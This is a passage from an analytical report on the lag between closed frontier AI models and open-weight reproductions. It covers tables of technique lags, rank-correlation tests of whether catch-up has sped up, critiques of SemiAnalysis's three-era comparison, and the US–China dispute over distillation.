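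Hidden questions don't explain the whole gap, either. The hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro still trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points, although CAISI estimated its score from only some of the puzzles. Like PortBench, the puzzles require an agent to work through many steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the eight months comes from hidden questions and how much from long tasks. The same difficulty applies to the threshold analysis, where the largest gap was in reasoning but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

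The best check on a technique's lag is a whole-model estimate based on the same kind of test. The score matches for R1, Qwen2-VL-72B, UI-TARS and Tongyi DeepResearch all come from public benchmarks, so the whole-model lag of four to six months on public tests is a closer comparison than the eight to ten months on private ones. If open developers have tuned their models to those benchmarks, private tests of the same techniques would probably show longer lags.

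## Have the lags shortened since 2022?

Open models have mostly matched the scores of newer techniques faster than those of older ones, but seven techniques are too few to rule out luck. The wait for downloadable weights shows no trend, and the wait for an open recipe may have grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but that result depends heavily on which pairs of models it compares.

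### The seven techniques in one table

The lags are in days. A minus sign means the open version came first, and "≤" means an earlier open version may exist.

| Technique | Introduced | Functional version | Open-weight version | Score match | Open recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuned with human feedback | Nov. 30, 2022 | ≤103 | ≤136 | 376 | 136 (fine-tuning only) or 702–731 (Tülu 3) |
| Long context, 100,000 tokens | May 11, 2023 | −6 | ≤142 (advertised) or ≤539 (usable) | 307–365, for a million tokens | ≤142 (extension only) |
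| Function calling | June 13, 2023 | −43 to −13 | ≤175 | 175 | ≤891 |
| Image input | Sept. 25, 2023 | −161 | −147 to −117 | ≤360 | −161 (data written by GPT-4) or more than 366 (Molmo) |
| Reasoning | Sept. 12, 2024 | ≤76 | ≤76 | 130 | 142–169 |
| Computer use | Oct. 22, 2024 | −204 to −175 | ≤91 | 91 | 283–313 |
| Deep research | Dec. 11, 2024 | ≤−346 | ≤140 | ≤240, from OpenAI's launch | 325–354 |

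Two of the score matches have their own start dates because the first product came without a score. The long-context lag is counted from Google's million-token model of February 2024, and the deep-research lag from OpenAI's launch in February 2025. If nobody has published a full recipe for a million-token model, the lag for that recipe was still running on December 5, 2026, at 1,010 days or more.

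### Counting pairs

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures whether a list of numbers tends to rise or fall. Seven techniques make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. In each pair, the technique that came later has either the longer lag or the shorter one. Then

τ = (L − S) / 21

where L is the number of pairs in which the later technique has the longer lag and S is the number in which it has the shorter. Chat took 376 days to a score match and reasoning took 130, so that pair adds one to S. If every later technique had a shorter lag, τ would be −1. With no trend it would be close to 0.

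Only the order matters, which suits these data because many of the figures are rough. The calculation below uses the middle of each range, the limit where only a limit is known, and the first figure where a cell has two.

| Test | Later lag shorter | Later lag longer | τ | Chance of a trend this strong by luck | τ with any one technique left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | 18 pairs | 3 pairs | −0.71 | 3% | −1.00 to −0.60 |
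| Open-weight version | 11 | 10 | −0.05 | 100% | −0.20 to +0.07 |
| Score match | 16 | 5 | −0.52 | 14% | −0.73 to −0.33 |
| Open recipe | 6 | 15 | +0.43 | 24% | +0.33 to +0.73 |

The chances come from counting the possible orders of the lags. Seven lags can fall in 5,040 orders, and in 152 of them (3%) at least 18 pairs point the same way.

The strong result for functional versions is misleading because code that calls a closed model passes the test. Once GPT-4 was on sale, anyone could write a loop around it that clicked buttons or searched the web, and some people did so long before a company sold the same thing. GPT Researcher's lag of −346 days or less mostly reflects how late Google released its own version.

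Score matches took 130, 91 and at most 240 days for the three techniques from late 2024, compared with about a year each for chat and image input. But chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in seven.

For open recipes, the sign of τ depends on what counts as a reproduction. If the chat recipe must be as ambitious as Tülu 3 and the image recipe must not use data from outside vision models, τ falls from +0.43 to −0.14, with Molmo entered at its minimum lag of 366 days.

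The trends can also depend on other start dates. Measuring the computer-use lag from OpenAI's Operator instead of Anthropic's beta weakens the score-match trend from τ = −0.52 to −0.33. Measuring the image-input lag from the feature's announcement leaves τ at −0.52. For open-weight versions, τ is −0.33 if the chat lag starts with the InstructGPT paper and +0.14 if the image-input lag starts with the announcement.

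With only seven cases, at least 18 of the 21 pairs have to agree for a trend to meet the usual 5% standard, so a real but moderate trend would probably go undetected. False trends are also possible, since the chance that at least one of four independent tests reaches the 3% level by luck is about one in nine.

The dates are also unevenly spread. Four techniques arrived within ten months of each other, then almost a year passed, and the other three arrived within 90 days. So the calculation compares 2023 with the end of 2024 and can't show whether reproduction has sped up since then. The sample also includes only techniques that outsiders managed to reproduce, which may make the lags for the later techniques look shorter than they should.

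### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in August 2026, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In their account, each era starts when a leading company releases an impressive model, and other developers then work out how it was built and catch up. They measure how long open models take to match the closed model they treat as the start of each era.

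They chose four benchmarks for each era. For early scaling these were school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. For agents they were command-line work, web research, the τ-bench banking tasks and software engineering. On each benchmark they set the era's best score to 100 and scaled the others to match, then averaged the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 75.7 on this composite. Llama 2 reached only 39.9, and Llama 3.1 405B finally passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with 86. DeepSeek's R1 began the reasoning era 12.1 points behind, and R1-0528 closed that gap with 78. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 with 56.3. (The scale restarts in each era, so 56.3 doesn't mean that Kimi K2.6 is weaker than R1-0528.)

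| Era | SemiAnalysis's pair | Time to catch up | Other defensible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B | About 16–17 months | 8–9 months to Mixtral 8x7B, on MT-Bench and MMLU; 7.5 months from GPT-4o to DeepSeek V3 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview to R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 4.3 months to R1-Zero, on mathematics and science |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 6 months from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2 |

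The times in the first column roughly halve, but a different choice of matching model in any row can break the pattern. If Mixtral counts as the match for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first era took no longer than the second. If R1-Zero counts as the match for o1-preview, the second era took less time than the third.

This comparison uses GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 because SemiAnalysis, in its account of the first era, treats V3's score of 94.1 as a match for GPT-4o's 95.5. The lag between these two models was a month shorter than the lag in the reasoning era. Most of the shortening may therefore have happened within the first era, when open developers first obtained enough chips and data, rather than between eras.

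The lag in the second row can also be longer on a different benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* covers WeirdML, a private test in which models write machine-learning code for unfamiliar problems. Open models had not caught up with o1 on that test after 11 months, despite the release of R1-0528 and several newer Chinese models.

The start of the agent era is the hardest to defend. Cloutier and colleagues begin it with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, because most experts regard that model as the first reliable agent. They also credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with being the first successful product of this kind, and it became generally available six months earlier. An era that starts when users notice a big improvement will tend to start late, and a late start makes for a short lag. Epoch AI's index gives an idea of the effect. It rates Opus 4.5 at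 149.9 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0. Starting the clock with GPT-5 gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of 8.4 months, about the same as in the reasoning era. (That index covers much more than agent work, and its margins of error are several points wide.)

Even without these objections, three lags would be weak evidence of a trend, because they would come out in falling order by chance one time in six.

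SemiAnalysis's figures show no shortening when the lag is counted in model releases instead of days. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing each catch-up time by these intervals puts open models about 2.3 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Open models now match a given frontier model sooner, but the leaders have still released about as many successors by then, or more. This is an improvement for people who want last year's ability for free, but it changes little for a company that competes on having the best model.

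### Shrinking, steady or growing?

Other measurements don't show a halving. The May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the gap between open models and the frontier a "constant-ish lag." Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 index points for January 2023 to October 2025 and at 8 (90% interval 7 to 11) for the first five months of 2026. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) judged in February that a gap of about six months was "holding steady."

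The least encouraging evidence comes from comparing countries. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI's chart shows the best Chinese models falling further behind the best American ones over time.

Raschka's lags at release don't halve either. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's, released more than two years earlier, and R1's was longer than both. SemiAnalysis's slowest catch-up ends with the same Llama model but starts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

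Careful people can disagree about whether the gap is shrinking because the trend depends on the measure. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Across 18 of the firm's benchmarks, however, the average gap was almost flat, at just under five months. The coding gap had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. On the day of the predicted tie, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on another of the firm's indexes.

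A benchmark's scale can also create a trend. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap between a developer whose computing power grows quickly and one whose power grows more slowly must eventually shrink to zero, because both run out of room to improve. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, the gap may never close.

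If an open model always trails by one unit of ability on the curve CAISI uses, it solves 27% of a benchmark when the closed model solves 50%, and 95% when the closed model solves 98%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3 although the difference in ability is the same. Measuring the lag in days avoids most of this problem, because the open model still needs just as long to reach 98%. But anyone who treats a score three points lower as a match will record the match too early, and this will happen more often as a benchmark ages.

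### Why reproduction might have sped up

If score matches got faster between 2023 and 2024, the most likely reason is better open base models. Alpaca's developers had to wait for LLaMA, but by late 2024, outsiders who wanted to try reasoning or computer use could start immediately from Alibaba's Qwen models. If that is the reason, open-weight versions should also have arrived sooner, and the table doesn't show that. Most of the open-weight entries are upper limits, though, so the actual lags may have shortened somewhat.

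Scaffolds explain less, since matching a score also requires a capable model. Deep research depends on its scaffold more than reasoning or computer use does, but it took the longest of the three to match.

Outsiders matched o1 faster than ChatGPT, even though OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1 and had described its chat training months before releasing ChatGPT. The supply of training recipes from open developers has improved, however. Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories deliberately build on one another's ideas, which lets new standards spread quickly. This sharing would help the second and third open versions of a technique more than the first.

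Fast copying was also possible before 2022. AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the broad outlines of its design. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shapes fit the real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold didn't match AlphaFold 2's score, but it was a working version of a hard technique, and the time it took is in the same range as the lags of 2023 and 2024.

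Ho suspects that a breakthrough also makes imitation faster, because other developers learn that the technique is possible and assign more people to it. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models internally about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

The lags can shorten only so far. In Ho's illustration, a company that understood a new method immediately might still need about three months for a new training run. That wait applies more to whole models than to techniques that developers can add in post-training. Copying doesn't eliminate research either, since the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

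Other factors tend to lengthen the lags. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead, given their developers' much greater computing power. It predicts that closed models eventually will, because companies whose agents people use at work can learn directly from those users. Open developers have fewer such users, and some may run short of money.

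### What distillation can and cannot explain

Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaVA all used distillation in early 2023, when lags were supposedly long. Distillation can therefore explain any shortening since then only if developers now use it more or benefit more from it.

Ho guesses that developers need several times less computing power with distillation, but that this isn't enough to offset a rival's tenfold advantage. Ho calculates that training on R1's reasoning takes about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks they were tuned for and worse elsewhere.

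Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the attention to distillation distracts from training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, which trailing companies, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. If so, part of the lag is the time until the price drops.

The US government disagrees. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide their customers' identities. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and say it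 significantly shortens their timelines.

China rejected this the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

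Reporting since then supports parts of both accounts. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. As early as November 2024, researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

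The release dates of the models in the advisory weaken its case as it applies to the lag between o1 and R1, which matters most here. NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and according to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks later, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used their answers only to train later versions. The list doesn't include o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match with R1. The listed models that DeepSeek could have used for the original R1 are mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length.

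The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had 37 days to collect the data and train on it. That is enough time for post-training but hardly enough to train the core of a new model.

Distillation may still have been important. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs, but neither government has offered such a test. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's experiment on an Alibaba model that predates o1, in which reinforcement learning alone greatly improved the model's mathematics. On that evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and money on many models, but it isn't the main reason an open model matched o1-preview in 130 days.

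### Models the public never sees

The lags in the table start with public access, so the recent ones are underestimates if companies now hold back their strongest models longer than they used to.

In SemiAnalysis's figures, the catch-up time fell by 111 days between the reasoning era and the agent era. Longer delays before release would cancel that drop only if Anthropic held back Opus 4.5 for 111 days longer than OpenAI held back o1-preview. The two delays SemiAnalysis gives, 218 days for GPT-4 and an assumed 114 for Fable 5, suggest that delays have shortened instead. But they cover only two models, both eventually released to the public.

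The effect on a single lag can still be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 as long before its release as SemiAnalysis assumes for Fable 5, Moonshot was really 178 days behind. (Moonshot presumably had its own model for a while before publishing the weights, which would shorten that figure again.)

Withholding a model may also slow imitators. Ho points out that rivals can't distill a model they can't use, so a company that keeps its best model for itself or chosen customers both hides and protects its lead. A technique that exists only inside such a company has no introduction date, so outsiders can't start timing its reproduction until they learn that it exists.
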